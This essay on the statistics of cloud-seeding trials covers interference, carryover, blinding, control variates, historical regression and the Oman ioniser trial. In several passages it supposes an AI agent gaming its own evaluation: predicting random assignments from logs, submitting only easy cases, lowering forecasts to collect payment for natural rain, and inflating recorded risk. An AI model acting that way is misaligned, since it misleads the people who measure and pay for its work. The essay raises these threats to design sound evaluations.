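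Even moderate interference can distort the result. To estimate the effect of seeding in a crossover experiment, researchers commonly divide seeded by unseeded snow in each range, multiply the two ratios and take the square root. Suppose seeding adds 10% to whichever range the crew targets, but seeding the upwind range also adds 5% downwind. The estimate is then √(1.10 × 1.10/1.05), or an increase of about 7%. If seeding the upwind range instead takes 5% of the snow from the downwind range, the estimate rises to about 13%, even though the true benefit to the two ranges together is smaller. Including more storms would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

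An AI agent that books hospital appointments can also affect the comparison group. If it gets its patients seen sooner by taking slots that patients in the comparison group would have had, that group waits longer and the agent looks more effective than it is. A hospital could avoid this by randomly assigning whole departments that don't share appointments, but it would then have far fewer units to compare.

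### Effects that outlast the treatment

Seeding one day may also affect the next. Long (2001), in *Review of Persistence Effects of Silver Iodide Cloud Seeding*, describes measurements at two sites in the Colorado Rockies showing raised concentrations of ice nuclei for two days after seeding. He also summarises a 1966 analysis by Bowen, who calculated that a true increase of 30% would look like only 9% if 70% of the effect carried over into the following unseeded period. Crossover trials are especially vulnerable to this carryover because neither area stays unseeded throughout.

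Rottner, Brown and Foehner found no effect in Colorado and New Mexico when they compared the seeded and unseeded periods as originally defined. When they removed the first six hours of each unseeded period, the seeded periods had more precipitation, and when they moved those hours into the seeded group, the difference grew. Long takes this as a clear demonstration that silver iodide lingered after seeding. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because moving wet hours into the seeded group raises the estimate whatever made them wet. Those hours may have been the end of a natural storm.

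However, Gabriel, Avichai and Steinberg found no carry-over in Israel's crossover trial, whether between seasons, within seasons or from day to day. Gabriel later argued in *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification* that when statisticians oppose crossovers for fear of contamination, meteorologists should ask for the evidence and judge it themselves. This seems right, but it works only if someone measures the contamination, as the Wyoming team did.

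Researchers can reduce carry-over by leaving gaps between treatments. The Wyoming team planned gaps of four hours and lengthened them after the counter detected drifting silver iodide. Bowen recommended randomising weeks rather than days and keeping one area permanently unseeded. A trial in Tasmania alternated years of random seeding with years of no seeding. These precautions leave fewer units, so researchers lose some statistical power to reduce a bias whose size they may not know.

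### Who knows the assignment?

Blinding means hiding the assignment from people who could affect the result if they knew it. In Israel 4, the staff who judged the weather did not know the assignment until they had committed to a day. They had to know it afterwards because some of them directed the seeding.

The people who measure the outcome can remain blind throughout. *How we fooled ourselves about the effectiveness of cloud seeding* (Rangno, 2025) describes a large randomised trial in Colorado in the early 1970s, with up to 87 recording gauges. An independent contractor measured the precipitation without knowing which days the crews had seeded. In Wyoming, the staff who checked the gauge data did not know the seeding decisions either. This mattered because the Wyoming trial discarded 23 of its 154 cases for faulty gauge data. Someone who knew the assignments could have created an effect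 of several per cent by rejecting high readings more readily on unseeded days.

Crews are harder to blind. In a Florida trial in the 1970s, aircraft dropped dummy flares on control days, but people could often guess from the clouds whether the flares were real. If seeding has a large visible effect, some guessing is unavoidable. Guessing does the most harm when the same people can still decide to end a day early or leave out a cloud.

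A separate problem is that an operator who can guess the next assignment can influence which storms enter the trial. Suppose the operator knows that seven of every 14 assignments are for seeding. By always guessing whichever option has more assignments left, the operator would be right about 63% of the time and could be certain about one assignment in eight. That is enough to steer many of the better storms into the seeded group.

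Gabriel recommended dividing the statistical work in a trial between two people. One would work closely with the meteorologists to design the trial and explore the data, and the other would supervise the trial and do the main analysis from a distance. He thought one person would struggle to do both jobs well.

### Drawing lots for an AI agent

A trial of the hypothetical drone fleet could follow the Israeli order of events. The agent declares a storm suitable and submits its plan to a system it can't alter, which draws the assignment only after receiving the plan. Every storm the agent submits stays in the analysis, even if a drone breaks down or the agent later reverses its decision. The researchers should also report how much of the winter's snow came from storms the agent never submitted, because an agent that submits only the easiest storms may get a good result that provides little evidence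 about the others.

The agent must also be unable to infer the next assignment. Hiding the balancing rule from staff was a reasonable precaution in Israel, but an agent with access to the log of past assignments might work out the pattern. Tossing a coin for each storm solves this, because earlier tosses don't help predict the next one. Over 206 storms, coin tosses would typically leave each group about seven storms away from an even split, which would reduce precision by less than 1%. The random numbers have to come from outside any computer the agent can read or control.

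Researchers can blind a pilot by using dummy flares, but they usually can't blind an AI agent to whether it is acting. They can still blind the people or software that score the outcomes by removing anything from the records that shows who handled the case.

Finally, the agent's model, prompts, tools and memory should all stay fixed. If the developer wants to keep improving the agent, the researchers should declare beforehand that they are testing a changing system, record which version handled each case, and keep randomly assigning cases within every version. If they compared storms handled by a new version with unseeded storms from before the update, a change in the weather could look like an improvement in the agent.

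The randomization test remains valid in a trial with several versions of the treatment, because if no version has any effect, relabelling the storms as seeded or unseeded wouldn't change their outcomes. But the estimated effect is an average over all the versions and may not apply to the one the water agency buys.

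## How do control areas and forecasts reduce the noise?

A control variate is a quantity that seeding can't affect but that rises and falls with rain in the target area. Israel 4 used forecasts as its control variate, which reduced the apparent gain from 19% to 1.8%. Most earlier trials used a target-control design, in which the control variate is rain in a nearby control area. If the control area was also wetter on seeded days, natural weather probably explains part of the extra rain in the target area.

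Researchers combine the two comparisons into a double ratio:

DR = (Rₛ / Rᵤ) / (Cₛ / Cᵤ)

Rₛ and Rᵤ are the target area's average rain on seeded and unseeded units, and Cₛ and Cᵤ are the averages of the control variate on the same units. A double ratio of 1 means no effect, and 1.10 means a 10% increase. For Israel 4, Benjamini and colleagues give these averages:

| | Seeded units | Unseeded units | Ratio |
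|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rain | 15.77 mm | 13.27 mm | 1.188 |
| Forecast rain | 11.90 mm | 10.21 mm | 1.166 |

Dividing the first ratio by the second gives about 1.02. The team published 1.018, and rounding in the printed averages is just large enough to explain the difference. Based on the forecasts, the seeded units would have averaged about 15.5 millimetres without seeding. They averaged 15.8, so the estimated effect of seeding is only 0.3 millimetres of the 2.5-millimetre difference between the two groups.

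### How much noise a control removes

A control variate must be unaffected by the treatment, or the estimate will be wrong on average. It must also correlate highly with the outcome, or the correction will remove little noise.

The second requirement has a simple formula. Let Y be a unit's rain in the target area and X its control variate, with standard deviations σ_Y and σ_X and correlation r. Researchers can adjust each unit's rain by subtracting some multiple θ of the amount by which X differs from its average. The variance of the adjusted rain is

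σ_Y² − 2θrσ_Xσ_Y + θ²σ_X²

This variance is smallest when θ = rσ_Y/σ_X, where it equals σ_Y²(1 − r²). The best adjustment therefore leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the original variance, and the number of units a trial needs falls in the same proportion.

The table applies this rule to a true increase of 10%. It starts from the 690 units implied by Israel 4's actual noise and uses that experiment's correlations for coastal rain and for the forecasts.

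| Control variate | r | Variance left | Units for 80% power | Winters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 2,500 | 84 |
| Coastal rain | 0.65 | 58% | 1,400 | 49 |
| Forecast | 0.85 | 28% | 690 | 23 |

An experiment that uses the forecast needs about half as many units as one that uses the coast. A moderate correlation of r = 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance. Improvements matter most when the correlation is already high. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 would cut the remaining variance from 28% to 10%.

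These figures are approximate because the double ratio always corrects for the full percentage difference in the control variate, instead of using the best θ. If the target and the control vary by similar percentages, the fraction of variance left is about 2(1 − r), which is 30% for the forecast and 70% for the coast. With a correlation below 0.5, the double ratio would add noise. A regression ratio avoids this by dividing by the ratio that a fitted line predicts from the control. Silverman (2007), in *On the Use of Ratio Statistics*, cites Gabriel's finding that the regression ratio is always preferable when a suitable control area exists.

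### Why a forecast can be wrong and still work

The coast and the hills around Lake Kinneret often get different amounts of rain from the same storm, but a forecast can be made for the hills themselves. The Israeli team calculated forecast rain at the location of each gauge and dropped the matching forecast whenever a gauge failed to report. Seeding also can't affect a model forecast finished before the aircraft takes off.

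In 2003 the National Academies observed that if meteorologists could make perfect forecasts, they could estimate the effect of seeding by comparing each result with its forecast. They thought such forecasts were unlikely in the foreseeable future. A trial with randomly chosen unseeded units can use much less accurate forecasts, because it compares the forecasts for the seeded group with those for the unseeded group.

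In Israel 4, unseeded units received 30% more rain on average than the model had predicted. (The team puts the typical shortfall at about 12%, using a fitted line that gives large storms the most weight.) A proportional bias cancels out exactly in the ratio of the average forecasts. If every forecast had been 30% higher, the averages would have been 15.47 and 13.27 millimetres instead of 11.90 and 10.21, and their ratio would still be 1.166.

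A bias that differs between small and large storms doesn't cancel exactly, but random assignment prevents it from systematically favouring either group. Bias is dangerous when it depends on the assignment itself. If the forecasts had been 5% too low on seeded units only, the double ratio would have been about 1.07 instead of 1.02.

During the trial, the Israeli team switched its forecasting model from WRF to COSMO, whose forecasts correlated better with rain on unseeded days. It then ran COSMO retroactively for every unit since the start. Changing the control partway through a trial is usually a bad sign, because researchers may prefer whichever control gives the larger effect. This is less of a concern here because the team compared the models only on unseeded days, which doesn't reveal which model would make seeding look better.

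### The same correction in online experiments

Technology companies use this method under the name CUPED (Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data). The control variate is usually the same quantity measured for the same users before the experiment. Suppose shoppers who see a new website spend an average of $52 and the others spend $50, but the first group had already spent an average of $3 more the month before. If each extra dollar in the earlier month predicts 60 cents in the later one, the chance difference in earlier spending accounts for $1.80 of the $2 gap, and the adjusted effect is 20 cents.

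Deng, Xu and colleagues (2013) cut the variance in experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing by about half, so an experiment needed half as many users (*Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*). By the 1 − r² rule, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, between the correlations for the Israeli coast and the Israeli forecasts.

Companies can also use a prediction as the control variate, as the Israeli team did. In *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments*, Jin and Ba (2021) trained machine-learning models to predict outcomes from many facts about each user that the treatment couldn't affect. On LinkedIn's data, this removed up to 80% of the variance, and up to 30% of the variance that remained after CUPED. A flexible model can memorise the outcomes it trains on, including their noise, which makes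 its predictions look more accurate than they are. Jin and Ba therefore predicted each user's outcome with a model trained only on other users, a method called cross-fitting.

The closest online equivalent of a seeding trial is a switchback experiment, in which a company alternates a whole city or region between two systems. *CUPED on Steroids* (Pankratev and Arora, 2026) predicts outcomes in such experiments from several earlier periods, the place and the hour of the day. Better prediction can reduce the number of periods a company needs, but the paper also derives a limit on how much variance any adjustment of this kind can remove.

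The adjustment occasionally makes estimates less precise. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing*, report that it more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. This can happen when a company uses a single θ for everyone and the treatment affects some users much more than others. Estimating θ separately in each group solves the problem in large samples.

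### When seeding reaches the control

If seeding changes rain in the control area, the double ratio can show an increase where there was none, or hide a real one. The statistician Jerzy Neyman thought this happened often. His *Comments on the Special Issue of Communications in Statistics* (Neyman, 1979) discusses a trial in Tasmania in which the target area had 8% less rain in seeded periods than in unseeded ones, while the northern control area had 21% less. The double ratio is 0.92/0.79, an apparent increase of 16%. If the seeded periods were naturally dry, this is a sensible correction. But if seeding reduced rain across the island, the apparent increase would only mean that it reduced rain more in the control area than in the target.

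A control area can hide the effect of seeding if seeding also changes the rainfall there, which may have happened in a Swiss trial. On days with a stable layer in the atmosphere, the target area in Ticino had 64% more rain with seeding than without. Zurich, about 80 miles away, had 67% more, and Neuchâtel, about 120 miles away, had 57% more. With Zurich as the control, seeding appears to have done nothing. Neyman took the figures as evidence that seeding affects rain at great distances. If so, the double ratio, which divides the change in the target area by the change in the control area, would hide a very large increase.

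Chance is the simpler explanation, because naturally wetter weather on the seeded days would have raised rain in all three places at once, by similar amounts. Neyman's examples also point in opposite directions, since a site 65 miles from the target in an Arizona trial had 40% less rain on seeded days. Rain gauges alone can't distinguish contamination from natural weather, because both can produce the same totals. Forecasts made before seeding could help by showing whether Zurich was likely to be wetter on those days anyway.

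### Choosing the control afterwards

Researchers who choose a control after seeing the data can accidentally create an apparent effect. Suppose seeding does nothing, and each of ten candidate gauges would add an independent chance error of about 5% to the estimate. Choosing the gauge that makes seeding look most effective would add almost 8% on average. Because this increase comes from chance, it should disappear in new data.

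Something similar may have happened in Climax I, a randomised trial in Colorado. The experimenters chose its control stations halfway through. *Further Analyses of the Climax Cloud-Seeding Experiments* (Rangno and Hobbs, 1993) found that seeding had no effect on precipitation after that point.

Even a reasonable choice of control can change the conclusion. Silverman evaluated 43 years of nonrandomized seeding on California's Kings River by comparing its flow with that of unseeded streams. With the Merced River as the only control, the estimated effect was −0.2%, with a 90% confidence interval from −6.5% to +6.4%. Adding Cottonwood Creek as a second control raised the correlation with the Kings River's flow from 0.959 to 0.988 and the estimated effect to +5.1%, with an interval from +1.5% to +8.8%.

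Silverman preferred the second result because its control had the higher correlation. Choosing controls this way is sound, and the small rise in correlation removes about 70% of the remaining variance. But he calculated the correlations over a period that included the seeded years, whereas the Israeli team compared its models on unseeded days only. He also called the study exploratory and recommended randomised experiments to confirm its results.

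### When storms change the relationship

A control area can mislead if its relationship with the target area depends on the type of storm, even if it is uncontaminated and chosen in advance. In northern Israel, deep low-pressure systems bring strong westerly winds that carry more of the rain inland. Levin, Halfon and Alpert (2010), in *Reassessment of rain enhancement experiments and operations in Israel including synoptic considerations*, found that such systems accounted for 41% of the seeded days in the Israel 2 trial but 28% of the unseeded ones.

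Suppose every storm brings 10 millimetres to the coast, while the hills get 15 from a deep low and 10 from any other storm. With those shares of deep lows, the hills would average 12.05 millimetres on seeded days and 11.4 on unseeded days, while the coast would average 10 on both. The double ratio would show a gain of nearly 6% even if seeding had no effect.

Levin and colleagues checked this against central Israel, about 100 kilometres south, where crews seeded only on days when they did not seed the north. On the north's seeded days, the double ratio of inland to coastal rain was 1.15 in the centre and 1.13 in the north. *Comment on "Reassessment of rain experiments and operations in Israel"* objected that the imbalance in storms explains only part of the Israel 2 result. Levin (2011) replied that the imbalance was one of the reasons for the apparent effect.

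Researchers can reduce this problem by including wind or storm type in the prediction, as a weather model does automatically. They should also use unseeded units to check that the prediction works about equally well in each type of storm.

### Sealing the forecast before an AI acts

In a trial of the hypothetical drone fleet, the forecast should come from a weather model that the agent doesn't control. The system that draws the assignments should store the latest forecast for every gauge before each draw, and nobody should be able to revise it afterwards. Weather models regularly take in new observations, so a forecast updated after the drones launch might be based partly on radar echoes from the seeded cloud. Correcting for that forecast would then subtract part of the effect of seeding.

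Sealing the forecast before the draw also prevents the agent from lowering it for seeded storms only, but the agent could still lower every forecast. That bias largely cancels in a randomised comparison, but many payment schemes have no unseeded group and pay for rain above the forecast. An agent that made all the forecasts 10% too low would earn money for rain that would have fallen anyway. The forecaster's inputs therefore need protection as well as its output.

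A hospital could face this problem if it judged an AI agent by comparing patients' outcomes with their predicted risk. If the agent writes the notes that another model uses to predict that risk, recording more symptoms raises the predicted risk and makes the agent's results look better. The hospital could avoid this by calculating the risk from records made before the agent became involved.

The developer shouldn't train the forecaster on the agent's results either. Suppose seeding increases rainfall by 10%, and the developer keeps retraining the forecaster on recent storms, with the drones' flight plans among its inputs. The forecaster will learn to predict 10% more rain whenever the drones are due to fly, and the measured effect will shrink towards zero. The developer should train the forecaster only on storms without seeding, and keep it fixed for the whole trial.

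## How far can a statistical model stand in for a controlled comparison?

Most cloud seeding is operational, meaning crews seed every suitable storm and someone estimates the effect later. This leaves no randomly chosen unseeded storms for comparison, so the estimate depends on a model of how much precipitation the target area would have received without seeding. Santa Barbara County's water agency had a long-running programme that nobody had tried to evaluate until 2013. That year, according to *Target/Control Analyses for Santa Barbara County's Operational Winter Cloud Seeding Program*, the agency asked North American Weather Consultants whether any method could show how well the seeding worked. The company searched for gauges with suitable records and chose three control sites and four target sites.

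### Predicting an unseeded winter

The usual method is historical target-control regression. The analyst finds an unseeded control area that gets its snow from the same storms as the target area. The analyst then uses data from the years before seeding began to fit a line that predicts the target area's snow from the control area's. Finally, the analyst applies the line to the seeded years and counts any difference between actual and predicted snow as the effect of seeding.

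The hypothetical drone fleet's basin collected 560 millimetres, compared with a long-run average of 500. Suppose a neighbouring basin averages 400, and the best line through thirty unseeded winters is

target = 20 + 1.2 × control

If the neighbouring basin collected 430 millimetres in the seeded winter, the line predicts 536 for the target. The estimated effect is 24 millimetres, or 4.5%, instead of the 12% the operator announced. Even with a correlation of 0.9 between the basins, single winters would scatter around the line by about 44 millimetres. After ten seeded winters, the standard error of the average effect would be about 16 millimetres, or 3%.

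Crews seed individual storms, but analysts usually compare whole months or seasons, which include both the storms a crew seeded and the ones it passed over. Hsu and Changnon explain in *Using Historical Data to Evaluate Two Large-Area Operational Seeding Projects* that using whole periods removes the crew's choice of storms from the comparison but makes an effect harder to detect.

The method assumes that the relationship between the two areas would have stayed the same without seeding. If the agency replaces a gauge in the target area and the new one catches 3% more snow, the model will show a 3% gain.

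### Eleven programmes in the Sierra Nevada

Silverman (2010), in *An evaluation of eleven operational cloud seeding programs*, applied a version of this method to rivers in the Sierra Nevada, where the oldest programme dated from 1951. He used annual streamflow at 34 points, corrected for dams and diversions. For each point, he divided the average flow in the seeded period by the average in the earlier period, then divided that ratio by the one predicted from a regression on unseeded rivers. He fitted the regression to all the years, including the seeded ones. He then reshuffled the years between the two periods 10,000 times to calculate 90% confidence intervals.

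| Measuring point | Programme | Correlation with controls | 90% interval for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area B | Upper American | 0.918 | +8.8% to +24.4% |
| Hetch Hetchy | Tuolumne | 0.922 | +2.4% to +7.5% |
| Pine Flat Dam | Kings | 0.975 | +1.3% to +6.6% |
| La Grange Dam | Tuolumne | 0.994 | −3.0% to +0.2% |
| Terminus Dam | Kaweah | 0.988 | −4.0% to +0.6% |
| Farad | Tahoe-Truckee | 0.961 | −6.9% to +1.5% |

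Sixteen of the 34 points had a significant increase and none had a significant decrease. Silverman attributed one of the increases to seeding by a different programme. He concluded from the other fifteen that six of the eleven programmes had worked, counting a programme as successful if it had a significant increase at one or more points.

Chance alone is a poor explanation for these results. If seeding did nothing and the test were valid, we would expect fewer than two of the 34 points to show a significant increase. But many of the points share the same controls, so one mistake could affect several of them. In the northern half of the western slope, all seven significant increases came from comparisons with the same two rivers, the Cosumnes and the Yuba. None of the four points there with a different pair of controls had a significant increase. Seeding may have worked better in the seven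 basins, but a gradual fall of a few per cent in the Yuba's recorded flow could have produced a similar pattern.

The two results for the Tuolumne River are also hard to reconcile. Hetch Hetchy supplies about 42% of the flow at La Grange Dam, so even the smallest gain in Hetch Hetchy's interval, 2.4%, should have raised the flow at La Grange by about 1%, which is above the top of that dam's interval. This 1% already allows for dilution by water from unseeded streams, which Silverman suggests as the explanation.

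The most worrying result comes from the West Walker River, on the eastern side. Its flow during the seeding programme was higher than predicted from the years before 1948, with an interval from +1.5% to +8.3%. Silverman then tested the years from 1948 to 1979, before the programme began, and found almost the same increase, from +1.5% to +8.0%. He thinks silver iodide probably drifted over from the Mokelumne programme to the west. But that programme started only in 1954, and he found no effect at either of its own measuring points. The relationship between the West Walker and its control river may have changed for some other reason. He tested the years before seeding only on the eastern side.

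### Droughts, choices and missing lotteries

Programmes often begin because the target area has been unusually dry. On the Kern River, operators resumed seeding in 1977 because of a severe drought, and later suspended it in several very wet years. Suppose a basin received 10% less snow than its control predicted in the last five of thirty historical winters, which led farmers to hire a seeding company. Those five winters lower the historical baseline by 1.7%, so a return to normal weather will look like a gain from seeding of about that size. Pausing in wet years can bias the estimate in the opposite direction if the analyst leaves those years out. Hsu, Gabriel and Changnon list these starting and stopping effects among the main problems in evaluating operational seeding.

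The estimated effect of seeding can depend heavily on the choice of controls and regression method. Hsu and Changnon evaluated a programme in Kansas that seeded from aircraft to increase rain and reduce hail. In the eastern half of its target area, the estimated gain in April rain ranged from 0.2 to 2.1 centimetres, depending on which control areas and which of two regression methods they used. Over the whole season, they found no significant change in rainfall there or in a second programme in Oklahoma.

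The p-values are also less secure than those from a randomised trial. Israel 4 assigned seeding at random, so when its team reshuffled the labels, it was repeating the real procedure. Nobody chose the Sierra's seeded years at random, and most of them form one unbroken block at the end of the record. Reshuffling them therefore treats the 1930s and the 1990s as interchangeable. Silverman writes that his test doesn't require one year's data to be independent of another's, but that is true only if the years were assigned at random. Even if someone had picked the starting year at random from forty candidates, there would be only forty possible results, so the p-value could never be below 1/40.

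In simulations that Hsu and Changnon cite, regression tests on historical data produced up to twice as many false positives as they should have. Hsu and Changnon therefore recommend halving the threshold for significance. Their main positive finding was a 39% fall in hail losses in the eastern part of the Kansas programme's target area, with a p-value of 0.06. That would not be significant even at the 10% level, because halving lowers the threshold to 0.05. Silverman is similarly cautious about the effects he found in the Sierra, and says that new randomised experiments must confirm them.

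### Which years were really unseeded?

Historical regression also requires accurate records of where and when crews seeded. US law requires operators to report their work to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which publishes the reports. GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026) examined a random sample of 111 of the 1,084 files in NOAA's database. It estimated that 78% of the initial reports, which operators file before they start, and 21% of the interim and final reports had at least one error. Most of the errors GAO counted were missing or incomplete items rather than false statements.

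Some of the missing items are the ones an evaluator needs most. Each initial report must include a map of the target and control areas, but about 32% had no map and another 36% had an incomplete one. In four of the ten states GAO checked, publicly reported seeding was missing from the database. If an analyst uses a basin as a control without knowing that someone seeded it, the comparison may hide a real effect. The reporting form also doesn't specify a unit for the amount of silver iodide used, so one operator could answer in grams and another in pounds.

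Lamb and Donohue (2026), in *Using Synthetic Control to Assess the Climatological Significance of Cloud Seeding*, are using these reports to study 832 periods of seeding since 2000. Synthetic control is related to historical regression, and combines several untreated places into a weighted average that closely tracked the target before treatment. A language model extracted the details from the reports, with 98% accuracy on 200 hand-labelled reports. That figure doesn't account for details that operators left out or reports they never filed.

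### Randomising without leaving storms unseeded

Operators have good reasons to prefer historical regression. It is cheap because agencies already measure streamflow, and it can draw on decades of records. Silverman's interval for Pine Flat Dam implies a standard error of about 1.6%, compared with 7% in Israel 4. Israel 4 would have needed about 20 times as many storms to match that precision. Customers who have paid for seeding also don't want crews to leave half the storms unseeded, especially during a drought.

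In 1981, Gabriel and Changnon proposed a compromise in *Piggyback Weather Experimentation*. Crews would still seed every suitable storm, but a random draw would determine the treatment. Nobody knew which seeding rate was best, so one storm might get 300 grams of silver iodide an hour and the next 3,000. Blinding the crew would be easier than in an ordinary trial because a storekeeper could supply the chosen mixture in an unmarked container.

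A piggyback trial compares ways of seeding with each other, so it can't directly measure the effect of seeding compared with no seeding. If two seeding rates produce different amounts of rain, at least one of them must affect rainfall, though one rate could be reducing it. If many such trials found no differences between widely varying methods, that would be a reason to doubt that any of them work. These trials also take longer, because two ways of seeding probably differ less from each other than seeding does from no seeding. In Gabriel and Changnon's example, a conventional trial needs 8 years to detect a 20% effect, while a piggyback trial needs 16 years to detect a 14% difference between methods.

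Another suggestion is to leave a random 20% of storms unseeded, if farmers will accept it. At Israel 4's noise level, detecting a 10% effect this way would take about 1,080 storms instead of the 690 needed with an even split. The trial would last longer but leave fewer storms unseeded, about 216 instead of 345.

### Ionisers on a random schedule

A trial in Oman combined random assignment with a detailed statistical model. It tested ionisers, arrays of high-voltage wires that electrically charge dust particles in the air. In theory, rising air carries the particles into clouds, where the charge helps droplets merge into raindrops. The operators began with two ionisers in the Hajar Mountains in 2013 and had ten by 2017. They drew up each year's schedule in advance, randomly choosing half of the working devices to run each day, whatever the weather.

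Chambers, Beare and colleagues analysed the results up to 2018 in *Nudging a Pseudo-Science Towards a Science*. By then the network had 201 rain gauges. They expected any effect to fall within a corridor downwind of each ioniser, 30 kilometres wide and 70 kilometres long. Gauges in these corridors recorded rain 4,168 times, counting each gauge on each day separately. In 2,176 of these cases at least one upwind ioniser was on, and in the other 1,992 they were all off.

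Their model predicts the logarithm of the rain y at gauge i on day t:

log yᵢₜ = xᵢₜα + zᵢₜβ + uₜ + eᵢₜ

Here x contains the gauge's elevation and the rain expected from conditions upwind, and z records which active ionisers were upwind of the gauge. The coefficients α and β are the sizes of their effects. The term uₜ is a random effect shared by all gauges on the same day, and e is the remaining noise. Statisticians call this a mixed model because it combines fixed coefficients with random effects.

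Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities, so in the model, measured rain equals natural rain times an enhancement factor, exp(zβ). The third ioniser's coefficient was 0.238, which gives a factor of 1.27. If a gauge behind it recorded 10 millimetres, about 7.9 would be natural rain and 2.1 would be due to the ioniser, according to the model. Two of the ten ionisers had negative coefficients, meaning that when those ionisers were on, gauges behind them recorded less rain than expected. Across all the gauges, Chambers and colleagues estimated that the ionisers had increased rain by 16.2%, with a 95% interval from 10.1% to 23.1%.

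### How 16% became 7%

*Bias-Adjusted Attribution Estimation for Rainfall Enhancement Trials* (Tho, Chambers and Welsh, 2026) reanalysed the same data with the same fitted model and estimated an increase of only 6.7%, with an interval from 2.2% to 12.9%. The estimates differ because the two analyses converted logarithms back to millimetres in different ways.

Simply reversing the logarithm in a model of log rainfall underestimates average rainfall, because very wet days raise the average much more than they raise the average logarithm. As part of its correction for this, the first analysis multiplied every enhancement factor by 1.092. But the enhancement factor didn't need this correction, because the analysis estimated natural rain from the measured rain, which already includes the very wet days. The multiplier also applied to gauges with no active ioniser upwind, so the analysis attributed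 about 8% of the rain there to the ionisers. Dividing the original result of 1.162 by 1.092 gives 1.064, a 6.4% increase in rainfall.

A much smaller correction is still necessary because the coefficients are estimates. If β̂ is an unbiased estimate with a normal distribution, exp(−β̂) is too high on average by a factor of exp(½ × variance). For the third ioniser, the excess is only about 0.4%. Tho and colleagues calculate the correction separately for each gauge and day, and it disappears when no active ioniser is upwind.

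The older method also involves an arbitrary choice about how to divide its correction between natural rain and enhancement. When Tho and colleagues applied that method, they got a smaller multiplier than the original analysis and an increase of 12.5%. They then simulated 500 trials with a known effect. The older method overestimated the effect by 8.2 percentage points on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 23% of the time, compared with 96% for the new intervals. These simulations are good evidence that the new arithmetic is right, but they can't show that the model describes Oman's weather correctly, because the simulated rain came from the same model.

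### Dry gauges and weak forces

The smaller effect is still statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.0026, but that figure may be too low. The random schedule switched whole ionisers on or off for a day, so every gauge behind one device shared the same setting. A single storm can bring rain to several of those gauges and miss the ones behind another device. The new analysis accounts for rain that is heavier everywhere on a given day, but not for this local clustering, which Tho and colleagues leave to future work. The first analysis included a randomization test, but it redrew the settings separately for each gauge and day. Chambers and colleagues report that any correlation between nearby gauges was small. They also published their data, so other researchers could repeat the test by redrawing the settings for whole ionisers.

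Both analyses use only gauges that recorded some rain, which excludes more than 92% of readings. This can mislead if the ionisers affect whether a gauge records any rain at all. Suppose four gauges would naturally receive 1, 1, 10 and 10 millimetres, and an ioniser prevents the two light showers. The average among the gauges with rain rises from 5.5 to 10 millimetres, even though the total drops from 22 to 20. Chambers and colleagues justify the restriction with earlier Australian trials, in which ionisers did not seem to affect how often it rained. Including the dry gauges would avoid having to assume that the same was true here.

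The physical theory is weak too. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that most scientists in the field think the electrical forces are too small to make cloud droplets merge much faster, although some recent studies contradict this. Nobody measured the process inside the clouds over Oman. One of the four authors worked for Australian Rain Technologies, a company whose website hosts the trial's reports.

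A weak theory is a reason to demand stronger statistical evidence. Even if the p-value of 0.0026 is correct, the data are at most about 50 times as probable under the best-fitting effect as under no effect. Someone who had given ionisation a one-in-fifty chance of working should now give it about an even chance. The random schedule makes this better evidence than a historical regression, but a reasonable sceptic would need another trial to be persuaded.

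### An AI agent's own log

When an AI agent chooses its own cases, its log has much the same limits as the records of an operational seeding programme. Suppose an agent and the human staff of a help desk each solve 70% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones. If 80% of the agent's cases and 30% of the staff's are easy, the agent will solve 64% of its cases and the staff 49%. A statistical model can correct for this if the log records how hard each problem was, but not if the agent judged the difficulty from something nobody recorded, such as the tone of a phone call.

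Even a complete log may contain no comparable cases. If the agent always passes billing disputes to the staff, there is no evidence of how well it would handle them, and any estimate for those disputes is an extrapolation. The log should at least include every case the agent considered and declined, along with the information it had at the time. Without these, the log lacks information about the untreated cases, like a seeding report without a map of the control area.

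Companies often introduce an agent everywhere at once and compare the results with a forecast based on earlier months. They can test this method as Silverman did for the West Walker, by applying it to a period before the agent arrived. If the model shows an improvement in that period, the company shouldn't trust its later results. Passing the test is weaker evidence in the model's favor, because something else may have changed when the agent arrived.

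A company that doesn't want to withhold the agent from anyone can run a piggyback trial by randomly assigning each case to one of two versions of it. This would show which version works better, but both could still be worse than the staff they replaced. To check this, the company would have to send at least a small random share of the cases to the staff.

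## Why did the Colorado snowfall results fail to repeat?

In the 1960s, researchers at Colorado State University ran three randomised trials in the Rockies, all of which appeared to show that seeding greatly increased snowfall on relatively warm winter days. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences accepted the evidence in 1973. By then the federal Bureau of Reclamation was three years into a much larger trial designed around those results. That trial found no overall increase distinguishable from chance, and the earlier results proved unreliable when people checked them.

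Lewis Grant, who led the research, joined the university in 1959 because he needed an academic post to win federal grants, according to Colorado Central Magazine. He began experiments the next year on Chalk Mountain, across the highway from the Climax mine. *Wintertime Orographic Cloud Seeding* (Rauber, Geerts and colleagues, 2019) gives the dates and designs of the trials that followed.

| Trial | Years | Unit assigned at random |
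|---|---|---|
| Climax I | 1960–65 | 24 hours |
| Climax II | 1966–70 | 24 hours |
| Wolf Creek Pass | 1964–70 | Whole winter |
| Colorado River Basin Pilot Project | 1970–75 | 24 hours |

### Twice the snow on warm days

The experimenters grouped days by the temperature at the 500-millibar pressure level, about 5.5 kilometres up. In Climax I, when that temperature was −20°C or warmer, seeded days had 50 to 100% more snow than unseeded days. A 1968 report raised the increase to more than 100% and gave a 10 to 20% decrease in snow on colder seeded days.

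The experimenters believed that winter cloud tops over Climax were usually near the 500-millibar level, so the temperature at that level would indicate how cold the cloud tops were. They thought clouds with tops warmer than −20°C had too few natural ice nuclei to snow efficiently, and that silver iodide would supply the missing ones. Below about −24°C, they thought there were already enough natural nuclei, so seeding could not increase snowfall.

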